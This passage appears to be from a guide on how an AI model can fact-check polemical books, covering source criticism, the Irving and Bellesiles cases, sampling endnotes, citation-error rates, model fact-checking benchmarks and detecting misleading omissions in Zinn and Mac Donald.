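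A narrow causal claim can still be a factual one. Vallejos Calderón writes that public pressure forced Google to give up water cooling in Cerrillos. The sequence of events is consistent with this: residents objected in 2019 and went to court in 2020, and Google applied for air cooling in 2022. But the sequence doesn't prove why Google changed its plans, and cost might have been one reason. An internal memo or a witness could settle the matter, so the assistant should label this a factual claim that is plausible but not yet established. It should label "Resistance is what brings empires down" a theory, because evidence of that kind couldn't settle so general a claim.

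Words like "plunder" both describe and condemn. The assistant can separate the two by swapping in a neutral word and seeing what is lost. If "plundered the water" becomes "took the water", the lost part is the charge that the taker had no right to it. The assistant can partly check that charge. According to the letter by Ríos Ríos, the company's rights came from four existing wells, and the authority had approved their transfer to the site in April 2019, so this was not plunder in the legal sense. Hao might answer that the law is part of the problem, since she told Drilled that Chile privatised most of its water because of its history of dictatorship. Whether a legal right obtained under such a system is fair is a question of theory, and the assistant should say so instead of marking the word true or false.

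"Rubber stamp" is easier to defend because officials left a record. According to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, the water authority asked for more evidence twice in 2019, and on 31 January 2020 it still found that the company had not ruled out serious harm to the aquifer. The environmental assessment service asked the authority to clarify on 4 February. Three days later the authority replied that the effects would apparently be nil, though it still called the company's information deficient. The project won approval that month. The court found the authority's position contradictory and poorly reasoned. The sudden reversal gives Hao's phrase real support, although most people would not call a process with months of objections a rubber stamp.

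Some numbers are disputed because people disagree about what to count. The Riverside total includes the water that power stations use to generate electricity for AI. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher whom Taft interviewed for the Undark article, increasingly thinks that data centres' totals should leave this water out, because people don't usually count it for other industries. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by two Harvard researchers who treat cooling and electricity as separate problems. Neither approach makes the Riverside figure false. The assistant should state what the number includes, for example "1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons withdrawn, including water used by power stations". The number is then a documented fact to check against the Riverside researchers' paper, and the decision to count power stations is framing.

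## Checking the facts against their sources

Once an assistant has worked out which of a book's statements are documented facts, it can check them. Polemics often have hundreds of endnotes, but an endnote only shows where the author claims to have found something. Someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the sentence, and then decide whether to believe the source.

### Four questions about a source

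Source criticism breaks the decision whether to believe a claim into four questions. Suppose *Sold Downstream* says that the company cut off 900 households in one week of 2011, and cites a newspaper in an endnote.

1. Where did the claim originate? If the reporter took the number from a campaign leaflet, the leaflet is the source to judge, and the assistant should find out who wrote it and why.
2. How close was the source to the event? An engineer's log from that week is better evidence than a councillor's memory ten years later.
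3. Are the witnesses independent? Three newspapers that copied the leaflet amount to one witness, a problem that may also have affected the inflated water figure in *Empire of AI*.
4. Does other evidence corroborate the claim? The company's own records would be especially strong, because the company had no motive to exaggerate.

People do not ask these questions automatically. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Sam Wineburg had eight historians and eight able high-school students think aloud while reading documents about the battle of Lexington, where the American Revolution began. The historians nearly always checked who had written a document before reading it, but the students did so only about a third of the time. The historians also compared the documents and ranked a school textbook extract near the bottom for trustworthiness, while the students tended to trust it most. The study was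 small, but some of the historians specialised in other periods, so knowledge of the Revolution cannot explain the whole difference. An assistant makes the same mistake as the students if it believes a claim because it appears in a calm, textbook-like summary.

### What Richard Evans found behind David Irving's notes

A writer can know what questions to ask about a source and still apply them unfairly. In 2000 David Irving told the High Court in London that a historian should consider whether a document is authentic and reliable, why it exists and what its author was in a position to see. Irving had written more than 30 books, most of them about the Second World War. He was suing the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel because she had described him in *Denying the Holocaust* as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence.

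The defendants had to prove that her charges were substantially true. Their chief expert on Irving's methods, the historian Richard Evans, followed Irving's notes back to the original documents and wrote a 740-page report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*. In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, the judge, Gray (2000), stressed that he was assessing how Irving had treated the available evidence, not ruling on what happened in Nazi Germany. An assistant can likewise separate whether a source supports a sentence from whether the sentence is true. The first question is narrower and usually easier to answer.

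One of the disputed passages concerned a kosher grocery that a Nazi squad ransacked around the time of Hitler's failed putsch in 1923. Irving wrote that Hitler, acting to maintain order, sent for the lieutenant responsible and expelled him from the party while Hermann Göring "goggled". Irving relied on a policeman's testimony at Hitler's trial but did not name the policeman. Evans identified him as Hofmann, a loyal Nazi who had taken part in the putsch. Evans found nothing in the testimony about Hitler sending for anyone or Göring goggling, and the reprimand had come before the putsch, so it could not have been an attempt to keep order during it. Irving defended the goggling as author's licence. He said he had read Hofmann's five-page testimony but had not "paid attention" to what it revealed about Hofmann's background.

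In another book Irving wrote that Jews committed 31,000 cases of fraud in 1930, "mainly insurance swindles". He cited Interpol figures carried by a German news agency. Evans found that the agency was a mouthpiece of the Nazi regime and that its article contained no Interpol figures. The article quoted a press conference by Kurt Daluege, a committed Nazi, and even he had not given the number 31,000. According to the defence, official statistics showed that courts had convicted no more than 74 Jews of insurance fraud. Cases outnumber convictions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Gray agreed that Irving should not have cited Daluege without qualification.

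Some of the errors came from reading too much into a genuine document. In November 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wrote "no liquidation" in his note of a telephone call about a transport of Jews from Berlin. Irving called this "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. The note referred to one transport, and there was no evidence that the instruction came from Hitler. In the next day's entry Irving misread the German word for "have" as "Jews". Himmler's handwriting was hard to decipher, and Gray accepted that this error, taken alone, could look like a simple mistake.

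Irving failed more clearly in his work on the 1945 bombing of Dresden. He had dismissed a supposed German order, which suggested the death toll might reach 250,000, as fake. After obtaining a copy in 1964, he told his German publisher that he had no doubt it was genuine, although the city's archivist had warned him that it was a forgery. When official reports later put the toll at about 25,000, he wrote to *The Times* to publicise the new figure. But in the 1990s he was still claiming 100,000 or more deaths, relying partly on second-hand estimates and letters from people he did not name.

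The defence presented nineteen examples of distortion in Irving's writing about Hitler, and Gray found the criticisms almost invariably well founded. He saw no case in which Irving misread evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. If the errors had been honest, he reasoned, "one would not expect to find this consistency". He also considered how gross some of the errors were, how poorly Irving explained them, and Irving's association with neo-Nazis. Irving had doubted genuine documents that hurt his thesis while accepting less reliable ones that helped it. Gray concluded that most of the falsification was deliberate, and the defendants won. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in July 2001, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

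Gray did not accept all of the defence's criticisms. The defence accused Irving of suppressing a widow's account of how Hitler reacted to a protest about a massacre in Riga, but Gray thought Irving was entitled to discount it because it was at least third-hand and came from an admiral who opposed the Nazis. Gray also praised Irving's military history as thoroughly researched. An author can be dependable on one subject and dishonest on another, so an assistant should say which parts of a book it checked.

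### The counts in *Arming America*

Evans could expose Irving because the documents had survived and could be found. Michael Bellesiles's *Arming America* (2000) posed a different problem, because much of its evidence was a count that only Bellesiles had made. Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued that early Americans owned few guns and that a gun culture emerged only as the Civil War approached. The book won the Bancroft Prize, one of the highest awards for American history, but Columbia University withdrew the prize in 2002.

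Much of Bellesiles's case rested on probate inventories, the lists of a dead person's belongings that appraisers drew up for a court. He presented a table of the percentage of inventories that listed a gun, by region and period. According to Emory Magazine, people at first dismissed the book's critics as a political backlash from the gun lobby. Then other scholars tried to reproduce the counts and failed. The law professor James Lindgren was prominent among them, and he described the affair as a scandal in the Yale Law Journal (Lindgren, 2002).

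Emory asked three historians from other universities to investigate. In their *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles* (Katz, Gray and Ulrich, 2002), they wrote that they could barely evaluate the table, because Bellesiles had listed forty counties without saying which records he used or how many inventories he counted in each.

Even so, a reader could have seen from the page that something was wrong. Another historian, Randolph Roth, had noticed that three of the four regional percentages in the first column were higher than the overall average. The fourth region, the frontier, would have needed an enormous number of inventories to pull the average down. In an invented version, three regions of equal size stand at 16, 16 and 18 percent, the frontier at 14, and the overall average at 14.5. The frontier must then supply about 81 percent of all the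 inventories:

0.81 × 14 + 0.19 × 16.7 ≈ 14.5

The committee also sent a research assistant to the Massachusetts archives. In Plymouth County, she found guns in 9 of 100 inventories from 1858 and 1859. Bellesiles had reported 19.2 percent for the rural northern coast. In Suffolk County, which is mostly Boston, she found guns in 10 of 133 inventories from 1830 and 1831, or 7.5 percent, while Bellesiles had reported 20.8 percent for the urban coast. For the last two periods in his table, she could not find Suffolk inventories detailed enough to count.

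Those new counts were lower than Bellesiles's. Low numbers from the 1830s and 1850s undermine his argument that gun ownership rose during the nineteenth century, even though they fit his view that guns were scarce. For the eighteenth century, by contrast, nobody could reproduce percentages as low as his. His figures were too high in one period and too low in the other, but both errors favored his argument. An assistant therefore has to compare each error with what the author needed to show at that point in the argument.

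On one surviving sheet of notes, Bellesiles recorded 5 guns in 39 inventories from Northampton County, Pennsylvania, a rate of 13 percent. The economic historian Alice Hanson Jones, apparently using the same records, had found 5 guns in 21 inventories, or 24 percent. Bellesiles had probably counted papers that Jones would not have classed as inventories, which might explain some of the low figures.

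Jones's work also led to the committee's most serious finding. Bellesiles had written of "integrating" her collection into his study, so most readers assumed that his table included her 919 inventories. When critics pointed out that she had found far more guns, he replied that he had left out her data because colonial governments were distributing weapons at the time. But he had labelled the column "1765-1790", with no indication that he had dropped the years that didn't fit his argument. The committee called this misrepresentation and found evidence of falsification in the table.

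The committee was more cautious about other records. Bellesiles said he had used probate records from San Francisco, but critics pointed out that the 1906 earthquake had destroyed them. He later produced papers from neighbouring Contra Costa County. The committee doubted his account but could not prove that he had invented the research. It attributed his errors in the Vermont records to careless work and found no serious problem of fabrication in those from Providence, Rhode Island. It also reproduced one of his tables of militia weapons with only minor differences.

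Bellesiles's passage on Connecticut shows how a number can change as writers pass it on. In 1746 an officer reported that all the men in his company had a good gun except 57. The historian Harold Selesky later wrote that in some companies as many as 57 men in a hundred lacked one. Bellesiles applied the figure to all Connecticut's troops, writing that 57 percent had no guns. In the reports that survive, 368 of 456 men, or 81 percent, were armed. Bellesiles's critic Lindgren also got the passage wrong. He claimed that Bellesiles had turned 57 percent armed into 57 percent unarmed, and an assistant that checked only Lindgren's article would have repeated that mistake.

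Bellesiles complained that the committee had impugned him over "three paragraphs and a table in a six hundred-page book", as History News Network reported. He was right that the committee had not been asked to examine most of the book. But the book was about how few people owned guns, so it depended heavily on its counts of guns, and his most systematic count of guns in private estates was unusable. Knopf stopped publishing the book.

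### How many notes to check

Neither investigation produced an error rate for a whole book. Emory told its committee which records to examine, and the defence in the Irving case chose its examples, which is a sensible way to test an accusation. To estimate how often an author's notes fail, an assistant should number all of them and choose some at random. Checking only the notes that look suspicious will make the book seem worse than it is, and checking those whose sources are easiest to find online could bias the result in either direction.

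Suppose the assistant checks 40 randomly chosen notes from *Sold Downstream* and finds that 4 do not support the sentences they are attached to. The error rate in the sample is 10 percent, but another 40 notes might have given a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how uncertain the estimate is. With *p* as the error rate in the sample, *n* as the number of notes and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

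(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 4 failures in 40, this gives a range of about 4 to 23 percent. A sample with no failures still leaves some doubt, because if 7 percent of a book's notes were bad, 40 random checks would miss them all about one time in twenty (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05).

Notes that the assistant cannot check need a separate category. Suppose it tries to check 40 notes, cannot open the archives or books cited in 15 of them, and finds 4 failures among the other 25. The total for all 40 could then be anywhere from 4 to 19. Counting the unchecked notes as correct would reward authors whose sources are hard to reach.

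A random sample of 40 from 600 notes has only a 1 in 15 chance of including any particular note, so it will probably miss the one that matters most. The assistant should check every note behind the claims that the thesis depends on, then use a random sample to judge how careful the author is in general. It should report the two results separately, since combining them would distort the error rate.

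### How many errors are normal

A 10 percent failure rate is less alarming when compared with ordinary scholarship, for which the best figures come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines a quotation error as a reference that does not support the author's claim. Paraphrases count as quotations, but misspelt names and wrong page numbers do not count as errors. The conference summary, *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, combines 46 studies that checked 32,074 quotations and references, and estimates that 16.9 percent were wrong. This includes 8.0 percent with major errors, where the source did not support the claim at all. The rate had not improved over the previous decade.

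Ten years earlier, the same researchers had produced a higher estimate in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which combined 28 studies and put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. The older number remains influential, and in 2026 researchers writing about medical references still said that roughly one in four contained errors, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

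These figures apply only loosely to polemical books. Medical authors mostly cite short papers that other people can find, whereas a polemicist may cite a 600-page report, an interview or a box of letters. Journals also send articles to expert reviewers, which most trade publishers don't do. Both differences could make errors more common in polemics, but nobody has shown by how much. The results of the medical studies also varied widely, so even another medical journal's error rate might differ a good deal from the average.

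A book that fails 4 checks in 40 could be more accurate than the medical average or somewhat less accurate. Even 10 failures in 40 would give a range of 14 to 40 percent for the whole book, which includes the medical figure. An assistant should hesitate to call either author unusually careless on that evidence alone. It should look at how serious the failures are, since a source that contradicts the claim is much worse than one that supports most of it.

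### When every error helps the author

An assistant should check whether the errors help or hurt the author's thesis, as well as how many there are. If nearly all of them help it, they may not all be honest mistakes. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the thesis, the chance that ten out of ten will help it is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The assistant should leave out errors that do neither, such as a misspelt name, and count related errors only once, such as ten wrong figures copied from one faulty spreadsheet.

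The calculation is worthless if the errors come from a hostile critic's list. Suppose *Sold Downstream* contains 20 errors, ten that help its case against privatisation and ten that hurt it. A critic who defends the water company publishes only the first ten. Someone who applies the formula to that list will get 1 in 1,024, even though the book's errors are evenly split. The critic chose errors that all lean the same way, so their direction is not evidence of how the author made them. The list doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many notes the critic checked and found correct.

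The listed errors may still be real, and one of them could disprove the thesis. *Bellesiles's Arming America Redux* (Cramer, 2017) points readers to photocopies of documents alongside Bellesiles's claims about them. Readers can compare the two without trusting Cramer, a longstanding critic of *Arming America*. An assistant should likewise check each claim in a critic's list individually.

Irving's opponents chose the nineteen examples at his trial, so it would be wrong to calculate odds from them. But their choice was less arbitrary than a typical critic's. In Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Day 19 Transcript* (2000), Evans confirms that he concentrated on a "chain of documents" that Irving himself relied on to show that Hitler was relatively friendly towards the Jews. Evans was therefore testing Irving's preferred evidence, and mistakes were likely to favour Hitler because Irving was using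 those documents to defend him.

The trial dealt with this problem better than a critic's article could. It lasted 32 days, and Irving cross-examined Evans at length. Irving had a strong motive to produce examples of his own errors that had made Hitler look worse. He did offer a list of unfavourable things he had written about Hitler, but these were not errors. When an assistant has only a critic's list, it can partly make up for the lack of a trial by looking for the author's reply and checking some notes at random.

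If the errors in a fair sample mostly favor the author's argument, that is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of lying. An author who rechecks only the figures that hurt the argument will publish mostly errors that help it, without inventing anything. Gray needed evidence about Irving's explanations, politics and double standards before he called the distortions deliberate. An assistant will seldom have that much evidence, so it should usually describe the pattern without accusing the author of dishonesty.

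### Quotations that nobody said

AI has made it much easier to publish invented quotations, an old kind of error. After The New York Times exposed invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, its author, Rosenbaum, eventually counted 26 that did not hold up. The nonfiction writer Bruce Barcott wrote in his newsletter, AI Humanist, that using AI to compile the book would not really have mattered if Rosenbaum had checked the facts and quotations in the finished manuscript.

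Random checks can easily miss a problem of that size. Suppose a book has 400 notes and 26 lead to bad quotations. A random check of 10 notes would miss all 26 about half the time, and a check of 40 would miss them about 6 percent of the time. For a recent book, an assistant should therefore check every quotation that supports an important point and search for several of the others.

To check a quotation, the assistant should find the exact words in the source, confirm who said them, and read enough of the surrounding passage to see what the speaker meant. In his recalled history of intelligent design, for example, C.W. Howell attributed real words to the wrong person. If a web search finds nothing, the assistant should call the quotation unconfirmed rather than fabricated, because many books and interviews are not online. A denial from the supposed speaker, or a full-text search of the cited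 book that doesn't find the quotation, is much stronger evidence that somebody made it up.

Invented sources still appear to be much rarer than misrepresented ones, at least in medicine. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes an audit of more than 2.4 million papers that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, or roughly one paper in 850, although the rate has risen sharply since 2023. About one medical reference in six does not properly support the claim it is cited for. Software that only checks whether each cited work exists would catch the fabrications but miss nearly all the other errors.

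### How well models check claims

In tests, how well AI models check facts depends heavily on the evidence they have in front of them. A team led by Matthew DeVerna at Stanford gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and asked them to pick PolitiFact's rating from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The team scored them on macro F1, which gives each rating equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The team's paper, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that models relying on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing at random would have scored around 0.16.

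Extra reasoning improved the scores by just 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but unevenly, partly because some models had trouble finding useful pages. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, the average score more than tripled, and the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

Neither end of that range predicts how well an assistant would check a book. The low scores are partly due to the six-point scale, on which answering "Mostly True" instead of "Half True" counts as wrong. The high scores came from models that were given summaries of the articles in which PolitiFact explained its ratings, which is close to giving them the answers. Most notes in a new polemic have no such summary. The models were also older than today's, but even a much better model cannot work out what a water company charged in 2006 by reasoning alone.

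Refusing to answer can also make a model look more or less reliable, depending on how one counts. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73 percent, but declined to classify 43 percent of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was 63 percent accurate and declined only 10 percent. If accuracy covers only the claims each model classified, as these figures imply, the results for every 100 claims were roughly:

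| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

The smaller model gave more right answers than GPT-4o, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. GPT-4o's behavior is safer for someone about to copy a figure into a letter to her council, provided that it explains what it could not check.

Saju and colleagues also found that all five models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. This is a problem when checking a polemic, because an assistant is most useful there for checking plain statements about dates, sums and events. When it can get the source, it should avoid judging these statements from memory. It can instead compare each one with the cited passage and quote both so that the user can see whether they match.

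## Judging selection, omission and wording

A book can mislead even if every endnote checks out, as *Sold Downstream* would if it left out the similar rise in bills in the next city. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for tracking slant in the news, argues that accurate but biased coverage can do more harm in total than fake news because far more people read it.

The standard definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in *Framing* (1993) reduced it to selection and salience. An author selects some aspects of a situation and makes them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, by placing them prominently, repeating them or linking them to familiar symbols. Authors can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. *Sold Downstream* does all four, presenting high bills as the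 problem, private ownership as the cause, greed as the fault and public ownership as the remedy.

Framing can change people's minds without any false statements. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said the first programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22 percent chose it when the description said instead that 400 people would die.

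Readers can also miss a fact that a book includes but gives little prominence. If the author mentions a government rebate once, in an endnote, and the 41 percent on thirty pages, most readers will remember only the 41 percent. An assistant should therefore note whether a concession appears, where it appears and how much space it gets.

### Five questions about selection

These questions turn the theory into something an assistant can check:

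1. What is the comparison class? A rise of 41 percent over ten years means little until the reader knows about inflation and what similar companies charged.
2. Is there a denominator? Cutting off 900 households in a week is alarming in a town of 10,000 homes and much less so in a city of two million.
3. Which periods or places are missing? If the city froze bills for three years before the sale, a graph that starts in the year of the sale will make the new owners look worse.
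4. Who does the author quote? Interviews with people in arrears show what being in arrears is like, but not how common it is.
5. What would a fair opponent add? Someone who supported the sale but cared about accuracy might point to the leaks that the company repaired.

### Anecdotes and denominators in Zinn

Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, a left-wing history first published in 1980, has sold more than two million copies. In *Undue Certainty* (2012), one of the best-known attacks on the book, the psychologist Sam Wineburg focused on the chapter about the Second World War and on how Zinn got from his evidence to his conclusions.

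Zinn wrote that there "seemed to be widespread indifference, even hostility" towards the war among Black Americans. Wineburg lists Zinn's three pieces of evidence: a Black journalist who described Black Americans as angry and apathetic about the war, a student who listed ways the armed forces and employers discriminated, and a poem in which a draftee says his fears are in America. Wineburg objects that three voices cannot show what nearly 13 million people thought, though he doesn't claim that any of them is fake. In the journal that had printed the student's complaint, he found a Black college president, Horace Mann Bond, who bristled at the suggestion that Black Americans did not care who won.

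Zinn took his evidence from two adjoining pages of another historian's book, Lawrence Wittner's *Rebels Against War*. He left out the figures on those pages showing that only 400 of the 42,973 conscientious objectors were Black. Wineburg estimates that Black men made up about 24 percent of those registered for the draft, so an equal rate of objection would have produced more than 10,000 Black objectors.

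Wineburg's denominator is almost certainly wrong. He sets 2,427,495 Black registrants against a total of 10,022,367, but *Thirty Years of Selective Service Racism* (Lawrence, 1971) reports that 16.6 million men signed up at the first registration in October 1940, 10.7 percent of them Black. The smaller total is close to the 10,110,104 men of all races whom the draft eventually inducted, according to the Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics*. Wineburg, or Wittner before him, probably compared Black registrants with inductees of all races. At 10.7 percent, the expected number of Black objectors falls to about 4,600. The actual number, 400, is still far lower, so his point holds in a weaker form.

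The number of objectors may not measure what people thought of the war. Draft officials decided who counted as an objector. Lawrence, who wrote his report to indict the draft system, argues that they recognised Quakers and Mennonites while persecuting Black religious groups. He reports that Black men made up 1 percent of those in the camps for recognised objectors but 18.1 percent of those in prison for breaking the draft law. Wittner's book puts Black registrants at 4.4 percent of the Justice Department's draft cases. The 18.1 percent figure is well above the Black share of registrants and the 4.4 percent figure is well below it, so a writer on either side could pick a suitable statistic. Kysia adds in *Bashing Howard Zinn* that many men who did not want to fight reported for duty anyway, and that refusing was especially risky for a Black man under segregation.

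The philosopher David Detmer, who has written a book defending Zinn, found in *History Distorted* that Wineburg had been selective too. Zinn gave five pieces of evidence on that page, and Wineburg left out two. One is an army officer's report that he had sat through hundreds of discussions among Black soldiers and found no interest in the war. In the other, the civil rights leader Walter White recalls his dismay when an audience of several thousand applauded the student's complaint. Both describe many people, so they are stronger evidence than the three pieces Wineburg kept, but they are still two men's impressions of groups that were not chosen to be representative.

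Detmer also objects that Wineburg dropped the words "seemed to be" and accused Zinn of saying that hostility "typified" Black opinion, when Zinn had written only that it was widespread. This is a fair complaint, and an assistant should quote an author's exact words before calling them exaggerated. However, if "widespread" means only that many people in many places felt this way, Zinn's anecdotes support the claim, but the reader still doesn't know whether those people were a tenth of Black Americans or most of them.

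Wineburg used the same kind of evidence himself. He called Zinn's book a perennial favourite in courses for future teachers, and Kysia notes that he cited four syllabuses. She also mentions a study in which three of 258 undergraduate survey courses in American history used the book. The study looked at a different kind of course, so it does not refute him, but four syllabuses, like one poem, are weak evidence of what is common.

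### Questions with one permitted answer

Wineburg counts 29 questions in Zinn's chapter, many of which allow only two answers. In one, Zinn asks whether America's war aims "were humanitarian, or centered on power and profit". A government can have both kinds of aim, but the wording excludes that answer. The surrounding evidence leads readers to the second answer, and they may feel they reached it on their own.

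The historian Aileen Kraditor described a related fault, asking what she called "yes-type" questions. A historian who asks whether the sources contain evidence of militant workers will find some, as will one who asks about contented workers. An assistant can make the same mistake when it searches. A search for "water privatisation bill increases" will return examples of increases, so the assistant should also search for cities where bills fell.

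Kysia reads Zinn's questions as invitations to think, and quotes his remark that they "deserve thought". To test whether a question is open, an assistant can rewrite it as a claim, such as "The United States fought for power and profit, not for humanitarian reasons". If the chapter includes no evidence against that claim, the question was an assertion.

Wording can also make an open question seem settled. Zinn wrote that if the Allies had let the emperor remain, "the Japanese would have agreed to stop the war". Wineburg objects to "would" because specialists on the surrender say nobody can know. He also faults Zinn for relying on a cable from Tokyo to its ambassador in Moscow without reporting the response. The ambassador replied that the proposals lacked substance, and the Soviets found them too vague. The words Zinn quoted from the cable appear in none of the decrypted messages. In an endnote,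 Wineburg traces them through two other historians to a paraphrase of an American official's diary.

Detmer replies that Wineburg left out Zinn's most relevant source, a 1946 American government survey. It concluded that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Omitting this made Zinn look more isolated than he was. The passage doesn't mention the emperor, though, so it supports Zinn's view that the bombs were unnecessary but not his claim that letting the emperor keep his throne would have been enough to end the war.

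Some disputes about wording are easy to settle with the full text. Wineburg says a search of Zinn's book for qualifying words "mostly comes up empty". Detmer counted 101 uses of "perhaps" and 130 of "seem", "seems" or "seemed", which disproves the claim as Wineburg wrote it. But Detmer gives no count for any other history book, so his totals don't show whether Zinn hedges more or less than most, and a "perhaps" on page 60 doesn't soften an unhedged sentence about Japan.

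### Where a comparison begins

Zinn wrote that German planes bombed Rotterdam, Coventry and other places "at the start of World War II", and that these raids were very small compared with the Allied bombing of German cities. Wineburg puts the deaths at about 1,000 in Rotterdam and 550 in Coventry, both in 1940. Zinn put the deaths in Dresden in 1945 at more than 100,000, a figure he took from David Irving. On those figures, Dresden was about 65 times as deadly as the two German raids combined.

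The ratio drops to 16 with the accepted maximum of 25,000 deaths for Dresden, and it reverses once Warsaw is included. The war began with the invasion of Poland in September 1939, and Wineburg gives a figure of 40,000 deaths for the German attack on Warsaw that month. Zinn's chapter does not mention Poland.

Kysia concedes the omission but says it does not matter, because Zinn was not excusing the Nazis. He had called Hitler's Germany an enemy of "unspeakable evil", and he gave the date of the Dresden raid, so he did not hide the five-year gap. She is right that he was not defending Germany. The omission still matters to his comparison, because a reader will take Rotterdam and Coventry as typical of what Germany had done by then. It matters less to his broader claim that the attacks on German and Japanese cities were the heaviest bombardment of civilians in any war, because Warsaw alone does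 not disprove it.

### Emphasis or misleading selection

Zinn openly took sides. The historian Robert Cohen, in History News Network's *When Assessing Zinn, Listen to the Voices of Teachers and Students*, quotes him saying that he prefers to tell the story of Columbus from the viewpoint of the Arawaks, the people Columbus found, and the Second World War "as seen by pacifists". Zinn adds that everyone has a limited ability to see history from other people's standpoint. Wineburg accepts that Zinn had the same right as any author to choose his topics and interpretation.

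Where they part is over what an author may leave out. Wineburg takes his test from Kraditor, who wrote that omitted data "must not be essential to the understanding of the data included". An assistant can apply it in three steps:

1. Write down the claim that a reasonable reader would take from the passage.
2. Add the omitted fact.
3. Ask whether the reader would now drop the claim or hold it much less firmly. If so, the selection is misleading. If she would simply know more, it is legitimate emphasis.

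Zinn's account of the Spanish-American War passes. He describes soldiers poisoned by rancid meat and leaves out Theodore Roosevelt's famous charge up San Juan Hill, but including the charge would not change what readers conclude about the meat. His comparison of German and Allied raids fails because including the bombing of Warsaw would change their conclusion. The result for the passage on Black opinion depends on the claim. After seeing the number of objectors, a reader could still believe that many Black Americans were bitter about the war, but should be slightly less confident that most were hostile. The change is slight because that number is a poor measure of opinion.

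Because Zinn declares his side, readers can understand why he quotes deserters more than generals, and they know to look elsewhere for the generals' view. But declaring a side does not entitle him to generalise from the people he quotes to a whole population.

How someone uses the book matters too. Cohen's article draws on letters to Zinn from more than a hundred students of one Oregon teacher, who assigned chapters alongside the standard textbook. Many of them learned to test one account against the other, and one asked Zinn whether his view was any less narrow than those he criticised. The letters come from a single enthusiastic teacher's classes, so they can't tell us how most students read Zinn, but they do show that his omissions matter less when students also read a book that covers what he left out.

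### The same questions for a book on the right

In *The War on Cops* (2016), the conservative writer Heather Mac Donald argues that people who accuse American police of racial bias wrongly compare the Black share of police shootings with the Black share of the population, and that they should compare it with rates of violent crime instead.

Invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that Black residents make up 13 percent of a city's population, 26 percent of the people its police shoot and 40 percent of those arrested for violent crimes. It is correct to say that their share of shootings is twice what one would expect from their share of the population, and also that it is about a third lower than one would expect from their share of arrests.

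The right denominator depends on the claim. If the claim is that police shootings fall more heavily on Black residents, the right denominator is population, and the arrest figures don't change the answer. If the claim is that officers are quicker to shoot Black people in similar situations, population is a poor choice because, as Mac Donald rightly argues, police do not meet everyone equally often. But arrests depend partly on where police patrol, and some shootings begin with a traffic stop or a call about a mental health crisis. A fair opponent would ask for the number of encounters of each kind and how many ended in a shooting. An author who offers only the arrest comparison as proof that bias is absent leaves out something essential, and so does a critic who offers only the population comparison as proof of bias.

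### Why omissions are hard to find

Anyone can challenge a false number because it is on the page. To notice that the neighbouring city's bills are missing, an assistant has to know about them already or think of looking for them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* about answer keys that models write. A reviewer can point to a wrong entry but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one. The models they tested detected wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

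Models have struggled to identify omissions even when given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a poem, number sequence or set of code changes, along with a copy that lacked some lines or numbers, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86. One possible reason is that a model's attention mechanism works by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved results considerably. Newer models have replaced all 14, but in 2026 models were still worse at finding omissions than insertions.

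The best recent evidence comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), in which models compared transcripts of medical consultations with notes of them. Each faulty note was paired with one that was identical except that it lacked the fault. When the fault was an added or altered fact, the models scored the faulty note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not fix this.

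Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It caught up to 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the complete ones. That still misses most of the notes with omissions, and an assistant judging a polemic has a harder job because it has no complete record of what happened to the city's water.

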